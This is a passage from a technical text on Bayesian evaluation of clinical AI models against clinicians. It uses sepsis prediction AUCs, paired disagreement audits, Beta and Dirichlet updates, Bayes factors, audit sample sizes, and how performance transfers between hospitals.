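For sepsis, a hospital can take a prior for the AUC of the model it has bought from the largest recent synthesis. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and found an average AUC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. These figures measure how well the models rank patients by risk, and the synthesis does not compare the models with clinicians.

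The prediction interval describes the range of AUCs a hospital might see in its own setting, whereas the confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average over all settings. The prediction interval is much wider because the studies differed so much from each other. A hospital that used the confidence interval as its prior would be almost certain of an AUC near 0.9, which the evidence doesn't support.

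Converting each AUC to log-odds, the natural logarithm of AUC / (1 − AUC), makes this prior easier to calculate with. An AUC can't go above 1, so its distribution is lopsided near the top of the scale. Log-odds have no upper limit, and a normal distribution fits them better. The average AUC of 0.913 becomes ln(0.913 / 0.087) = 2.35. The variance between settings was 0.665, and uncertainty about the average adds about 0.02, for a total of 0.685. The prior is therefore roughly a normal distribution with mean 2.35 and standard deviation √0.685 = 0.83.

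Suppose the hospital considers an AUC below 0.75 too poor to justify the extra alarms. In log-odds, 0.75 is 1.10, which is (2.35 − 1.10) / 0.83 = 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. About 7% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so before the hospital collects any data, there is about a 7% chance that the model's AUC there will be below 0.75.

The hospital then tests the model on its own patients and gets an AUC of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.03. In log-odds the estimate is 0.85. The standard error becomes 0.03 / (0.70 × 0.30) = 0.143. To combine the prior with the local result, the hospital weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error:

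- prior: 1 / 0.83² = 1.45
- local result: 1 / 0.143² = 49
- posterior mean: (1.45 × 2.35 + 49 × 0.85) / (1.45 + 49) = 0.89

The combined estimate of 0.89 converts back to an AUC of 0.71, with a 95% range of about 0.65 to 0.76. The prior had 3% of the weight and moved the estimate by only 0.01. The chance that the AUC is below 0.75 rose from 7% before the local data to 93% after.

A standard error of 0.03 requires roughly 100 patients with sepsis among 2,000 patients in total. By that measure, the prior provides only about as much information as three local patients with sepsis. Although it is based on 34 studies, they disagree so much that even a perfect summary of them would barely help predict the AUC at the next hospital. The prior has more influence when local data are scarce. With 10 sepsis cases among 200 patients, the same local AUC of 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.095,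 and the posterior estimate would be 0.77, with a range of 0.60 to 0.88.

The standard error measures only chance variation. If the local record has uneven testing or one of the other faults described earlier, the real uncertainty is larger and the local result should get less weight. Doubling the standard error to 0.06 would move the posterior estimate from 0.71 to 0.73.

### Which models count as similar

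The 34 studies include models for intensive care and for general wards, some predicting sepsis an hour ahead and others two days ahead. A hospital might prefer a group of studies whose models are more like its own. The first four rows below are from Lee and colleagues. The last is calculated from site results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed independent tests of prediction tools sold by Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records.

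| Models counted as similar | Average AUC | 95% range for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| All sepsis models (34 reports) | 0.913 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Those predicting more than 4 hours ahead (22 reports) | 0.926 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| Those predicting up to 4 hours ahead (8 reports) | 0.894 | 0.63 to 0.98 |
| Those with unclear timing (4 reports) | 0.858 | 0.18 to 0.99 |
| First version of Epic's sepsis model (11 sites) | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.77 |

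Splitting the models by how far ahead they predict changes little. The group with unclear timing is too small to be useful, since its range includes models that do much worse than guessing. A narrower group fits the new model better but has fewer members. A clinician faces the same trade-off when looking for past patients similar to the current one.

The results for Epic's model give a very different prior. On the log-odds scale, the AUCs from the 11 sites have a mean of 0.62 and imply a standard deviation of about 0.29 for a new site. Under this prior, the chance of an AUC below 0.75 is 95%, compared with 7% under the prior from all 34 reports. The sites are not very independent, because nine come from one study and the other two are from the University of Michigan. Still, Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, and none of the 11 results from outside the company reached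 0.76.

Outside tests of one off-the-shelf product can be a poor guide to another, even though the two may reasonably seem to have more in common with each other than with models that researchers built and tested themselves. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version of Epic's model at four health systems. These were all above the range that the first version's record implies, so a hospital that relied on that record when installing the second version would have started with too low an estimate. Epic had changed the type of model and let each site adjust it to local data, so a similar name and the same maker were poor grounds for treating the two versions as similar.

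Models for related tasks offer a rough check on the AUC of 0.913. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* reports an average AUC of 0.794 for models that predict death from sepsis and have been tested on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview that includes 33 reviews of early-warning and prognostic models, reports typical pooled AUCs between the high 0.7s and low 0.8s. These lower figures are a reason to ask whether 0.913 is too high, although predicting sepsis could be easier than these tasks.

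### Reasons to lower the prior

The most measurable problem is that developers usually test a model on patients from the same source as the ones they built it with. In Lee and colleagues' review, 25 of the 34 studies did this. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AUC fell by 0.037 on average when researchers tested intensive care models at new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in about one in twenty. Subtracting the average drop from 0.913 gives 0.876. With the same standard deviation as before, the chance of an AUC below 0.75 rises from 7% to 15%.

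Publication bias is harder to measure. Researchers are more likely to write up a model that works, and journals are more likely to accept it. Suppose 40 teams test a model, and half of them get AUCs around 0.90 and half around 0.80. If all the good results are published but only half of the poor ones are, the published average is 0.867, while the true average is 0.85. The effect on the spread may matter more, because poor results make up half of all the results but only a third of the published ones. A prior based on published studies therefore understates the chance that the model will perform poorly.

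Lee and colleagues ran a standard test for this bias and did not detect it (P = 0.17). But only 9 of the 34 studies reported enough data to be included, and a test on so few studies could easily miss a serious bias.

Reviewers can add to the optimism through how they select results. When a study compared several models, Lee and colleagues used either the best-performing clinically relevant model or the study's stated main model. Lyu and colleagues used the result with the highest AUC when several came from overlapping patients, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate the average algorithm's performance. As in the earlier example of four language models, the best of several scores is partly luck, but the inflation is smaller when the models are tested on the same patients, because their errors tend to coincide.

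Fourteen of the 34 sepsis studies used public datasets, mostly versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Counting them as 14 separate groups of patients makes the evidence look broader than it is, but it did not inflate the average. When Lee and colleagues kept only one report per family of datasets, the average rose slightly, to 0.923, and the prediction interval barely changed.

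That check can't rule out a subtler effect, which is that developers who work on the same public records year after year learn which methods suit those particular patients. The one report that remains in the analysis can benefit from this too. Testing on outside data doesn't fully solve the problem, because those data are often public as well. Of the 84 externally tested models in Rockenschaub and colleagues' review, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, another public American database, and 36 used nothing else. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* describes the same habit in studies that predict how sepsis patients will fare. The average fall of 0.037 may therefore understate the fall at a hospital very different from the ones in these databases.

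No one has measured how much to subtract for publication bias and the selection of the best model. Subtracting another 0.02 or 0.03 for both together would bring the center of the prior to about 0.85. This is a judgment, and another careful person could choose 0.80 or 0.87, so the hospital should check whether a different choice would change its conclusion.

### Comparing skeptical, neutral and optimistic priors

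Suppose the hospital will switch the alerts on only if there is at least an 80% probability that the AUC is 0.75 or higher. It can run the calculation with three priors:

- The optimistic prior takes the result from the 34 reports at face value (mean 2.35, standard deviation 0.83).
- The neutral prior has the same spread but centers on an AUC of 0.85 (mean 1.73).
- The skeptical prior uses the record of Epic's first model (mean 0.62, standard deviation 0.29).

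This table gives the probability that the AUC is at least 0.75, first with no local data and then with a local AUC of 0.80 from a small or a large study. In both studies, 5% of the patients have sepsis.

| Prior | No local data | 200 patients | 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| Neutral | 78% | 81% | 97% |
| Skeptical | 5% | 12% | 74% |

With 200 patients, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. The optimist would switch the alerts on, the skeptic would refuse, and someone with the neutral prior would only just agree. With 2,000 patients, the optimistic and neutral priors give nearly the same answer. The skeptic has moved most of the way toward it but is still below 80%.

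The skeptical prior is slow to change with the data mainly because it is narrow. Under this prior, an AUC of 0.80 is nearly impossible, based on 11 sites that all used one product. If the skeptic kept the same center but used the wider standard deviation of 0.83, the probability after 2,000 patients would be 94%. Even a prior of that width centered on an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, would give 92%. To remain doubtful after the large study, the skeptic has to be confident that the new model will perform like Epic's first one, which is hard to defend given the results for Epic's second version.

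A hospital that reports only the middle row would hide how much the result depends on the prior. It should give the result under each prior, explain where each prior came from, and describe what someone would have to believe to reach the opposite decision. For the large study, it could report that the probability of an adequate AUC is 97% to 98% under priors based on published sepsis models, and 74% for someone who expects the model to perform like the first version of Epic's. For the small study, the probability ranges from 12% to 90%, so the hospital should report that it doesn't have enough data to decide yet. It could then keep the model in silent mode until it has data on about 100 patients with sepsis.

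## Updating on the cases where model and clinician disagree

Once a hospital has a paired record, it can update its starting estimate with its own patients. The hypothetical audit by Amoei and colleagues shows how this works if the diagnosis is a simple yes or no. Its 1,000 cases fall into the four cells like this:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

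The model's accuracy of 92.5% and the clinician's 90.5% both include the 860 cases on which they agree. Only the 140 cases on which they disagree help determine which is more accurate, and the model was right in 57% of those.

### Why the agreements cancel out

Cases that the model and clinician both get right or both get wrong don't change the model's lead of 80 − 60 = 20 cases, because they affect both scores equally. Suppose the hospital adds 5,000 easy cases that both get right. The model's accuracy rises to 98.8% and the clinician's to 98.4%, so they look almost equal. But the model is still right in 57% of the disagreements, so the extra cases don't help someone decide which of the two to believe when they disagree.

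Bayes' rule gives the same result. Let d be the probability that the two disagree, and θ the probability that the model is right when they do. A case that only the model gets right then has probability dθ, and a case that only the clinician gets right has probability d(1 − θ). The probability of the whole record is a product with one factor per case. The factors containing θ multiply to θ⁸⁰(1 − θ)⁶⁰, and none of them comes from the 860 agreements. (This assumes that the prior for θ doesn't depend on how often the two agree.)

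The agreements do affect how big the lead is as a percentage of all patients. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, give a formula for comparing two treatments that works equally well for two diagnosticians:

share of disagreements won = 1/2 + difference in accuracy / (2 × disagreement rate)

In the audit, the model was right in 0.5 + 0.02 / 0.28 = 0.57 of the disagreements. With the same two-point difference in accuracy, that share would be much larger if the model and clinicians rarely disagreed.

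### Updating the Beta distribution

With the flat prior Beta(1,1) for θ, the 80 wins and 60 losses give Beta(81,61). Its mean is 81/142 = 0.57 and its standard deviation is 0.041, so the central 95% runs from about 0.49 to 0.65. One half is 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that θ is above one half is about 95%. The model is probably more accurate than the clinician, but its advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to winning nearly two disagreements in three.

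The 95% is the probability that the model has any advantage at all, however small. It is easy to confuse with the chance that the model will be right in the next disagreement, which is only 57%. After enough tosses, someone could be almost certain that a coin favors heads and still expect tails 43% of the time.

Published comparisons often report McNemar's test instead of a posterior. The test gives the probability that two equally accurate judges would split 140 disagreements at least as unevenly as 80 to 60, in either direction. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that this probability depends only on the disagreements. Here it is about 11%, above the conventional limit of 5%, so a paper would report "no significant difference". The same data make it about 95% probable that the model is better, but a reader could take "no significant difference" to mean that the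 model and the clinician are equally good.

The choice of prior matters little with 140 disagreements. A skeptic who expects the model and the clinician to be right about equally often when they disagree might start from Beta(10,10), which puts most of its weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Updating on the audit gives Beta(90,70), and the probability that the model is better is still 94%. With five disagreements, all won by the model, the flat prior gives 98% and the skeptical one 85%. Schepers and colleagues note that McNemar's test cannot reach the 5% significance level with so few disagreements. A hospital that bases its conclusion on only a few disagreements should report the result under both priors.

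### All four cells at once

The Beta distribution describes a single unknown proportion. An audit has four, one for each cell, and they must add up to 1. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to this situation by spreading belief over every possible set of four proportions. If the proportions are p₁ to p₄, the height of the distribution is proportional to

p₁ᵃ⁻¹ p₂ᵇ⁻¹ p₃ᶜ⁻¹ p₄ᵈ⁻¹

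where the positive numbers a, b, c and d set its shape. (This d has nothing to do with the disagreement rate.) With all four equal to 1, every set of proportions is equally plausible. The update adds the number of cases in each cell to the number for that cell, as with the Beta distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use the same update for the four cells of a table of true and false positives and negatives.

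Updating on the audit data changes the prior from Dirichlet(1,1,1,1) to a posterior of Dirichlet(846,81,61,16). The four parameters correspond, in order, to cases where both were right, only the model was right, only the clinician was right, and both were wrong. The posterior mean for each outcome is its parameter divided by the total of 1,004.

With this distribution, the combined probability of several cells follows a Beta, so the model's accuracy (the first two cells) is distributed as Beta(927,77). The split among a subset of cells depends only on those cells, so the model's share of the disagreements is still distributed as Beta(81,61). *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) similarly divides the table into a disagreement rate and several conditional error rates, each with its own Beta distribution.

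| Quantity | Distribution | Mean | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | Beta(927,77) | 92% | 91% to 94% |
| Clinician's accuracy | Beta(907,97) | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Disagreement rate | Beta(142,862) | 14% | 12% to 16% |
| Model's share of disagreements | Beta(81,61) | 57% | 49% to 65% |
| Shared errors | Beta(16,988) | 1.6% | 0.9% to 2.5% |

The comparison isn't a toss-up just because the ranges for the two accuracies overlap. The difference between them has its own distribution, with a mean of 2.0 percentage points and a 95% range from −0.3 to 4.3. About 95% of that distribution is above zero, which matches the result from the disagreements.

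The flat prior acts like one extra case in each cell. This hardly matters with 1,000 patients, but the prior can dominate the estimate for a rare outcome in a small group. Suppose 40 of the patients have leukemia and the record shows no shared errors among them. The flat prior gives an estimated shared-error rate of 1 in 44, or 2.3%, and that estimate is above zero only because of the prior. A prior worth ten cases in roughly the proportions of the whole audit, Dirichlet(8.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1), gives 0.2%. Forty patients are too few for the hospital to tell which estimate is closer to the true rate.

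### What two separate accuracies leave open

Many papers report one accuracy for the model and another for the clinicians but not the four cells. A reader can still work out what the disagreements could have looked like. Let s be the percentage of cases that both got wrong. In the audit, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases, so the clinician alone is wrong in 9.5 − s. The model alone is wrong in 7.5 − s. Together these make up the disagreements, 17 − 2s, and the model's share of them is

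(9.5 − s) / (17 − 2s)

The shared errors can range from zero to the model's total of 7.5%, so the model's share lies between 56% and 100%. The table shows how that share changes with the shared errors when both accuracies stay fixed. The last column gives the probability that the model is more accurate, starting from the flat prior.

| Shared errors | Only model right | Only clinician right | Model's share | Probability that model is better |
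|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 75 | 56% | 94% |
| 0.71% | 88 | 68 | 56% | 94% |
| 1.5% (the audit) | 80 | 60 | 57% | 95% |
| 4% | 55 | 35 | 61% | 98% |
| 6% | 35 | 15 | 70% | 99.7% |
| 7.5% | 20 | 0 | 100% | over 99.99% |

A model that is right in a larger share of disagreements isn't necessarily more useful. In the last row, the model is right in every disagreement, but trusting it would correct only 20 of the clinician's 95 errors. In the audit, trusting it in every disagreement would correct 80 of them but introduce 60 new ones. When the model's errors overlap more with the clinician's, the model is more likely to be right in a disagreement but can correct fewer of the clinician's errors.

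If the errors were independent, as in the second row, the model and the clinician would both be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven patients. The audit found 15, 2.1 times as many. To see how certain this ratio is, the evaluators can draw thousands of sets of four proportions from the Dirichlet distribution and calculate the ratio for each. The 95% range is roughly 1.4 to 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and some cases were probably hard for both.

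Assuming that the model and clinician make mistakes independently also gives a rough upper limit on how often they disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses independence to limit how often two tests can differ in patients with the disease, given each test's sensitivity. With the audit's accuracies, the same approach would allow disagreement in 2% to 15.6% of cases. The limit holds only if the model and clinician make mistakes on the same cases at least as often as chance would predict. It also barely narrows the range for the share of disagreements in which the model is right, which would still run from 56% to 100%.

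*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, another measure of overlap, to compare people with image-recognition systems. It compares how often two judges are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. A score of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases. The audit's score is (0.860 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) = 0.10. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a score can be read as the share of cases in which one judge copies the other. On this reading, the audit's results look as if one side had copied the other in about one case in ten and answered independently in the rest. Because errors are rare, even this little copying would double the number of shared errors.

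Models and physicians can be wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their errors were independent. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too. Physicians were wrong about 43% of the time overall, so if the errors were independent, the physicians would all have been wrong in at most three or four of the eight. Eight cases are very few, though, and the reference standard may be wrong in some of them. Everyone who gave the correct diagnosis would then appear to share an error, so evaluators should recheck the standard in these cases first.

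### When both give probabilities

A yes-or-no record counts a 51% prediction the same as a 99% prediction. Evaluators can account for this difference if they record the model's and the clinician's probabilities before the outcome is known. For each patient, they divide the model's probability for the actual outcome by the clinician's. Multiplying these ratios together gives a Bayes factor, which plays the same role as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

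| Patient | Model's probability | Clinician's probability | Condition | Ratio | Bayes factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | Present | 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | Absent | 0.90 / 0.70 = 1.29 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 70% | 20% | Absent | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | Present | 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | Absent | 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06 | 1.53 |

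With a cut-off at 50%, the model and the clinician disagree only about patients 3 and 4, and each is right about one of them. The Bayes factor is 1.53 in the model's favor, so someone who began with even odds on whose probabilities were better would now give the model a 60% chance. This is very weak evidence, as one would expect from five patients. If both had given a patient the same probability, the ratio for that patient would be 1 and the odds would not change, so here too only the differences between them count.

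This calculation compares the hypothesis that patients have the condition with exactly the probabilities the model gave against the hypothesis that they have it with exactly the probabilities the clinician gave. Both may be false. A large Bayes factor means that the model's probabilities fit the outcomes better than the clinician's did, but the model could still be badly calibrated.

The factor also doesn't measure how much better the model is. If the ratio averages 1.05 per patient (taking the geometric mean), the factor after 200 patients is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The evidence that the model's probabilities are better would be overwhelming, but the average improvement per patient would be small. Evaluators should report the size of the advantage as the average logarithm of the ratio, which, unlike the Bayes factor, doesn't keep growing as patients are added.

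A single confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions. If the model gives a condition a probability of 0.1%, the clinician gives it 10%, and the patient has it, the factor falls to a hundredth of its previous value. A doctor may think this penalty is fair, since near-certainty can stop people from looking further. Someone who finds it too harsh can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the condition is present, 0 if absent). Each patient adds at most 1 to the total before averaging. Lower scores are better, and for the five patients above, the model scores 0.11 and the clinician 0.13.

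Poor calibration lowers the factor even when the model ranks patients well. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100, as in the earlier example, would divide its Bayes factor by 100 for each woman who had cancer. A hospital could fix this by using earlier patients to rescale the probabilities, then comparing the model with clinicians on new patients. The factor also doesn't take treatment decisions into account, so it changes when the model and the clinician give risks of 1% and 3%, even if no doctor would treat those risks differently.

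A comparison of past accuracy covers only the forecasts in the record. *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* (2020) notes that the traditional Bayes factor compares forecasts only one step ahead. A sepsis model that is more accurate than nurses at predicting the next hour might be less accurate at predicting the next day, and the hospital would need a separate comparison to find out.

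A hospital that checks the results after every patient and stops when the model is ahead can wrongly conclude that the model is better. Even if the model and clinician were equally accurate, the Beta calculation would eventually show a 95% probability that the model was better if the hospital kept checking long enough. The Bayes factor is less prone to this error. If the clinician's probabilities were exactly right, the chance that the factor would ever reach 20 in the model's favor would be at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checked. Clinicians' probabilities are never exactly right, but *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives intervals for the difference between two forecasters that also remain valid under continuous checking.

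### How many cases an audit needs

The number of disagreements matters more than the number of patients when judging whether the model or the clinicians are more accurate. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the share of disagreements in which the model is right will lie entirely above one half. If the true share is 57%, the hospital needs about 380 disagreements, or about 2,700 patients at the audit's disagreement rate of 14%. If the model and the clinicians were each as accurate as in the audit but both were wrong on 6% of patients, the model would be right in 70% of disagreements. The hospital would then need about 47 disagreements, or about 930 patients.

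A hospital rarely knows the disagreement rate in advance, but it can measure it during the study. Schepers and colleagues propose counting the disagreements partway through, without checking which side was right, and adjusting the number of patients accordingly. This doesn't raise the risk of a false positive. In their simulations, studies that paused after 30 pairs of results needed on average about 23 more pairs where the disagreement rate was 30%, and 68 more where it was 17.5%. In both cases the chance of detecting the difference was about 84%. The method would suit an audit of a yes-or-no diagnosis well, because evaluators can see that the answers differ before they have any reference standard.

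The figure of 380 disagreements assumes that the true share is exactly 57%, but the true share is uncertain. Wilson, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies*, use assurance, which is the chance that a study will reach its target, averaged over the prior distribution. They apply it to sensitivity and specificity, but it works for disagreements too. Suppose the hospital plans a second audit and uses Beta(81,61) from the first as its prior. With 380 new disagreements, the assurance is only about 66%, because the true share may well be closer to one half than 57% is. Raising it to 80% would take about 900 disagreements, or 6,400 patients, if the hospital judged the second audit on its own cases alone. No number of patients could raise it above 95%, because there is a 5% chance that the clinician is more accurate.

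Measuring the rate of shared errors takes even more patients, because these errors are so rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the rate is more than 1.2 times what independent errors would produce, which in their example is a limit of 0.86%. The audit's interval for shared errors, 0.9% to 2.5%, lies just above that limit, so the model fails. But Amoei and colleagues estimate that a model whose errors were independent would have only a 3% chance of passing an audit of this size, because the whole interval has to be below the limit. In 1,000 cases, that allows at most two shared errors, when about seven are expected. With 20,000 cases, the chance of passing is still only 60%.

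Few hospitals can establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 patients. Amoei and colleagues advise a hospital whose interval includes the limit to collect more cases or restrict where it uses the model. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases for measuring error consistency, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. The audit has enough cases by this standard, but both accuracies are above 90%, which makes the estimate less stable. Adding harder cases would help measure the overlap, but the result would no longer describe the hospital's usual patients.

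Sometimes the hospital can decide with much less data than it needs for a precise estimate. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) plans a test of one model, which predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will get worse, and does not compare it with clinicians. A conventional calculation gave a sample size of 1,056 patients, and a 90% assurance of meeting every precision target required 1,181. Most of these patients were needed to estimate one measure of calibration precisely.

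They then asked how many patients it would take to choose correctly between treating everyone, treating no one and following the model. A sample of 306 was enough for 90% assurance of making the right choice. Going from 522 patients to 1,181 would have increased expected net benefit by only 8.8%. Net benefit is the credit for patients the model correctly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily. They recommended 522 patients. A hospital planning a paired audit could likewise ask whether more cases would be likely to change what it does.

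### Precise estimates from a bad record

All these calculations assume that the record is accurate. If evaluators collected it badly, a larger record can make them more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose the model and clinician are equally accurate, but the reference standard comes from the clinician's own notes, which wrongly favor the clinician in one in ten of the disagreements where the model is right. The model then appears to be right in 45% of disagreements instead of 50%. After 140 disagreements, the posterior gives an 88% probability that the clinician is more accurate. After 14,000, that probability is nearly 100%, and the 95% range for the share the model gets right is 44% to 46%, which excludes the true value of 50%.

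Another common mistake is to count related cases as independent. Suppose the audit's 140 disagreements were four scans each from 35 patients, and the same side was right about all four scans of each patient. The hospital would then have only 35 independent results, 20 for the model and 15 for the clinician. The posterior would be Beta(21,16), and the probability that the model is better would be 80% instead of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with questions clustered like these scans. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian one that accounted for the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. The same problem arises when a few clinicians supply most of the judgments, since the record may reflect their accuracy more than their colleagues'.

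Even with a well-collected record, the usual interval leaves out some uncertainty. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that it reflects only the limited number of patients in the test. The developers also had a limited number of patients, and a different set would have given them a somewhat different model. In the paper's case study, this variation in the model accounted for 12% of the total variance in the Brier score and 78% of the variance in a measure of calibration. A hospital that has locked its model can reasonably ignore this variation when judging that exact version, but it matters more to someone judging the method that produced the model.

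Evaluators can include their doubts about the record in the calculation. Suppose they think faults in the record could have shifted the share of disagreements the model got right in either direction, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Combined with the 4.1 points from chance, this gives √(4.1² + 5²) = 6.5 points. The probability that the model is better drops from 95% to 86%. With ten times as many cases and the same 57% share, it would rise only to 92%, because the extra cases reduce the chance error but not the faults. Checking the reference standard on a few hundred cases would then probably help more than adding thousands of new ones.

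## Carrying the estimate to another hospital, a later year or a new version

The Beta update adds every disagreement to the same two totals, wherever and whenever it happened. This is justified if the cases are exchangeable, which means that knowing where or when a disagreement happened wouldn't help anyone guess whether the model or the clinician was right. If it would help, the old cases are weaker evidence about the next patient, and giving them full weight can let a large old record outweigh a small local one that describes the hospital better.

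### What makes old cases different

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) brings together much of the evidence that performance changes between hospitals and over time. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUC was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that fall came from the outside patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. A model that predicts death from COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new group. Its predicted risks were even less dependable, since the number of deaths in a new group could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted.

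Measurements can differ as much as patients do. One model in the same collection looked for hip fractures on X-rays and had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight and other characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on the scanner used and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently relied far more on how that hospital system handled its patients than on the bones themselves, so its past accuracy would be no guide to its accuracy at a hospital that assigns patients to scanners differently.

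Changes in medical practice can also make a model less accurate. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Predicted deaths therefore went from 1.4 times the observed number to 2.7 times. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients as surgery and aftercare improved. Although its calibration worsened, EuroSCORE ranked patients by risk about as well throughout the decade, with an AUC that stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no steady decline. Van Calster and colleagues find that calibration is usually more fragile than ranking.

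A record of disagreements can go out of date even if the model performs as before. If the clinicians in the 1,000-case audit learn to avoid half of the 80 errors that they alone made, the model's accuracy is still 92.5%, but it is now right in only 40% of the 100 remaining disagreements, down from 57%. Moving the model to a hospital with better clinicians could have the same effect.

Recent studies still have these problems. In *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simple scoring model to identify dialysis patients who were not taking their medicines as prescribed. Its AUC was 0.72 on the 328 patients used to build it, who came from four centers in one Chinese province. When the researchers fitted the model to three centers and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each center, the pooled AUC was 0.60.

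The test of Epic's second sepsis model by Wong and colleagues is a much larger example. They set the cut-off at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flags that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

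A nurse who moved from Oregon to Michigan and trusted flags as much as before would trust them twice as much as was warranted. Part of the difference comes from how quickly the hospitals run blood tests. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

A model's AUC also depends on how evaluators score it, so a hospital can compare its own AUC with a published one only if both were calculated the same way. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when evaluators counted each hospital stay once, and 0.76 when they counted every score during the stay separately and checked whether sepsis developed at any later point in the stay.

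### A hierarchical model for records from several hospitals

With records from several hospitals, a hierarchical model can estimate how much hospitals differ. It assumes that cases are exchangeable within each hospital and that the hospitals are exchangeable with each other, meaning nobody could tell in advance which ones would do better. It allows for a case from another hospital to be less informative than a local one.

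Suppose five hospitals have each recorded 140 disagreements, and hospital A is the one from the audit.

| Hospital | Model right | Share | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 57% | 56% |
| B | 62 | 44% | 47% |
| C | 91 | 65% | 62% |
| D | 70 | 50% | 51% |
| E | 77 | 55% | 55% |

The five hospitals' shares average 54.3%, with a variance of about 60 squared percentage points. Some of this variance is luck, because even identical hospitals would have slightly different shares with 140 disagreements each. The variance from luck is 54.3 × 45.7 / 140, or about 18. Subtracting it leaves about 43 for real differences between hospitals, a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

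Since 43 is 71% of 60, the model keeps 71% of each hospital's distance from the average and treats the rest as luck. The last column shows the results. Hospital C, for example, moves from 10.7 points above average to 7.6. A hospital with fewer cases would move further toward the average, because luck would explain more of its result.

When a sixth hospital adopts the model, its best estimate before it has any data is the average of 54.3%. The variance of that estimate is 43 for differences between hospitals plus 60 / 5 = 12 for uncertainty about the average, or 55 in total. The standard deviation is therefore 7.4 points, and the 95% range for the new hospital is about 40% to 69%.

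The hospital then records 40 disagreements, and the model is right in 16 of them, or 40%. The variance from luck is 40 × 60 / 40 = 60. As in the earlier sepsis example, each estimate is weighted in proportion to one divided by its variance. The local result gets 55 / (55 + 60) = 48% of the weight and the average of the other hospitals gets 52%, so the combined estimate is 47%. The probability that the model is right more often than the clinicians when they disagree is about 32%.

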